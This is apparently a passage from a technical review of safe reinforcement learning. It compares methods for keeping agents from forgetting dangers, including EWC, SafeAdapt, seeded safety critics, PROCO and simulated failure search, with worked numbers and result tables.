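Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games. In one, Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the second task moves the holes. The table gives results on the original lake after training on the new one, averaged over ten runs.

| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes |
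|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods solved the new task every time, so SafeAdapt lost no performance there. In the EWC row, the agent chose safely in 94% of critical states, but an error on its usual route was enough to make an episode unsafe, so an average over states can be misleading. A danger model that recognises 94% of old danger states could fail in the same way.

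In the other game, Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt again kept every critical state safe, while the other two methods dropped to 93%. On larger lakes it still preserved safety completely, though it performed modestly worse on the new task at 8 × 8.

The guarantee requires a finite set of states and actions, because the method must check every critical state. It assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, and it covers only the original task, so it does not stop the agent from falling into the new holes. The certified region may not contain a good policy for the new task, and the bounds loosen as networks grow.

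A danger model might be easier to protect in this way, because the designer could certify its scores on a list of stored failures instead of on every state. Suppose a linear danger model gives a failure a logit of 4, using 100 features that each have a size of 0.5. If no weight moves by more than 0.08, the logit can fall by at most 100 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 4, to 0, so the score cannot drop below 0.5. A frozen Blocker is the extreme case, where no weight may move. Anisimov and colleagues did not test this use, and the guarantee would not cover failures missing from the list.

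### Starting with labelled examples

Protection can preserve only what a model has already learned, but a designer can teach it about a danger before the first accident by putting labelled examples in the buffer at the start. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, using a safety critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure. For each stored state, training raises the failure estimates for actions the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions already in the buffer. The critic therefore rates an untried action as dangerous until experience lowers the estimate.

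The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and rejects those that score above a threshold:

threshold = (1 − γ) × ( allowed failure rate − recent failure rate )

With γ at 0.99, an allowed failure rate of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the allowed rate, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent takes the candidate with the lowest score.

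In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. In a task where a car must avoid traps, the researchers then added 1,000 examples to the buffer before training, each labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. Failures fell further, and also fell for the other algorithms given the same examples. The paper shows the effect of these examples only as curves, without totals.

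Someone has to know where the traps are to provide the labels. The labels also cover only two episodes of 500 steps, so after a million steps of ordinary experience they would make up 0.1% of the data. Seeding therefore helps most at the start of training, and a designer who wants the examples to remain useful should keep them in a danger buffer.

The deliberate overestimate may not prevent later forgetting either. Once an agent has settled into a routine, the actions in its buffer resemble the ones its policy prefers, so the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The adjustments also apply only to stored states, so they offer little protection in situations the buffer no longer contains.

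With a stricter limit on failures, the agents had fewer accidents but took longer to earn the same reward. Even with the limit set to zero, they failed quite a few times early in training, before the critic was accurate.

### Generating violations from safe data

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, start from data without any violations, which is also what a safe agent's logs look like. Such data can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. If an engineer stops a robot just before it hits a wall, for example, the last recorded state looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the wall. Their method, PROCO, finds these states in four steps:

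1. A language model reads a plain description of the danger and writes a cost function, a short program that marks states as unsafe. Its instructions are to be cautious and include states close to the danger.
2. PROCO tests the program on up to 100 real violations, all of which it must catch, and checks that it flags an acceptable share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model tries again.
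3. A set of dynamics models learns from the safe data to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates the current policy for a few steps with added noise, and keeps only the simulated runs that end in a violation.
4. A danger model learns from the recorded and simulated data which states still allow an escape.

The danger model in the last step uses the same kind of formula as the critic for the robot with the bag of sweets, with the signs reversed:

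Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max( h(s), worst V(s′) )

Here h is 1 in unsafe states and can be set to −1 in safe ones, V(s′) is the lowest score of any action in the next state, and "worst" means the highest value among the dynamics models' predictions. If γ is 0.99, a state one step before an unavoidable violation scores 0.98, and a state two steps before it scores 0.96. A state from which the agent can stay safe permanently scores −1.

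Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, with three training runs each. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without | Average reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

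PROCO greatly improves safety but also greatly reduces reward. Some of the lost reward had come from breaking the rules. FISOR's average cost was 10.7 without PROCO and 0.6 with it. When the researchers gave both versions plenty of real violations, PROCO still improved safety but lowered reward somewhat.

A definition of danger written as a program stays fixed even if the agent trains for years. The dynamics models could still forget if they kept training on safe driving. PROCO trains them on a fixed dataset, so its results don't show the effects of repeated retraining.

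The data were also more helpful than a skilled agent's logs would be, because the researchers started with recordings that included many violations and deleted the unsafe parts, leaving the moments that led up to danger. A careful driver's logs may contain few such moments.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, using 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. A simulator trained on data without falls almost never predicts a fall. Policies that learned inside the simulators Singh trained from scratch fell or stood still in a separate physics model. The evidence comes from one robot with one gait and very little data, but a danger model that trains only on safe driving has the same problem.

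Other learned simulators do better. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations yet produced realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. An arm that stops short still moves much as it does when it succeeds, whereas a falling robot moves in ways that walking data do not cover. PROCO should work best for dangers that involve familiar motion, such as crossing a boundary line, where the physics is the same on both sides.

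### Seeking out failures in simulation

A conventional physics simulator can produce failures that no log contains. The designer can make the situations harder as the agent improves, so that it keeps producing failures. *SAC-Loco* pushes each simulated robot four times per episode, at random moments and with random force, and gradually increases the range of forces during training. It runs 4,096 simulations in parallel and counts a failure whenever the robot falls over or its body touches the ground.

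Random pushes are an inefficient way to find rare accidents, so some systems search for such accidents deliberately. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce failures of a driving system from any given traffic situation. The method needs neither an existing collection of failures nor prior knowledge of the system. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts with a snapshot of a collision and works backwards to plausible events leading up to it. Driving agents trained on the resulting scenarios drove more safely.

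Searching for crashes can take far fewer episodes than ordinary simulation. Suppose a designer wants 3,000 independent failures, enough to test a danger model for a miss rate of 0.1%. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash, ordinary simulation needs 30 million episodes. A search that finds a crash in one episode out of 100 needs 300,000, but the test then covers only the kinds of crash that the search tends to find.

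Searches can also find crashes that would never happen. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the central difficulty is finding scenarios that expose failures but are physically plausible. A danger model trained on implausible crashes might learn to recognise the simulator's oddities instead of the danger. *FailureGen* (2026) uses learned simulators to make videos of robot failures for training failure detectors, but notes that the full variety of rare failures remains hard to capture.

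A simulator can reveal an unexpected way for a known catastrophe to happen, such as rain and a parked van together hiding a cyclist. It still needs a rule that recognises the catastrophe, and it cannot produce an accident whose causes it does not simulate.

### What each approach needs and gives up

| Approach | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old examples once, and a known moment to measure importance | Some ability to learn new things |
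| Safe EWC | The same, plus a cost for every step | 22% of PPO's reward on the HalfCheetah, and most of the arm's success |
| SafeAdapt | A safe starting policy and a label for every action in every state | Some performance on larger tasks |
| Seeded safety critic | Labelled examples of a known danger | Learning speed, if the limit on failures is strict |
| PROCO | Varied safe data, a description of the danger and ideally some violations | Half or more of the average reward |
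| Simulated failures | A realistic simulator and a way to detect failures | Computing time, and accuracy where the simulator is wrong |

Records of the driving agent's early crashes are enough to calculate F for EWC or to certify a danger model's scores on known failures. Neither method can teach the model about a new kind of accident, and strong protection may make it harder for the model to learn from one. Training on new failures from a simulator would help, provided the model's weights can still change enough.

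Coursey and colleagues suggest applying EWC to the weights that matter for safety and keeping a replay buffer of safety-critical states, but they did not test the combination. It would suit a danger model well, because replaying failures would correct errors that EWC's penalty does not prevent, and the penalty would slow the forgetting of failures that training rarely replays.
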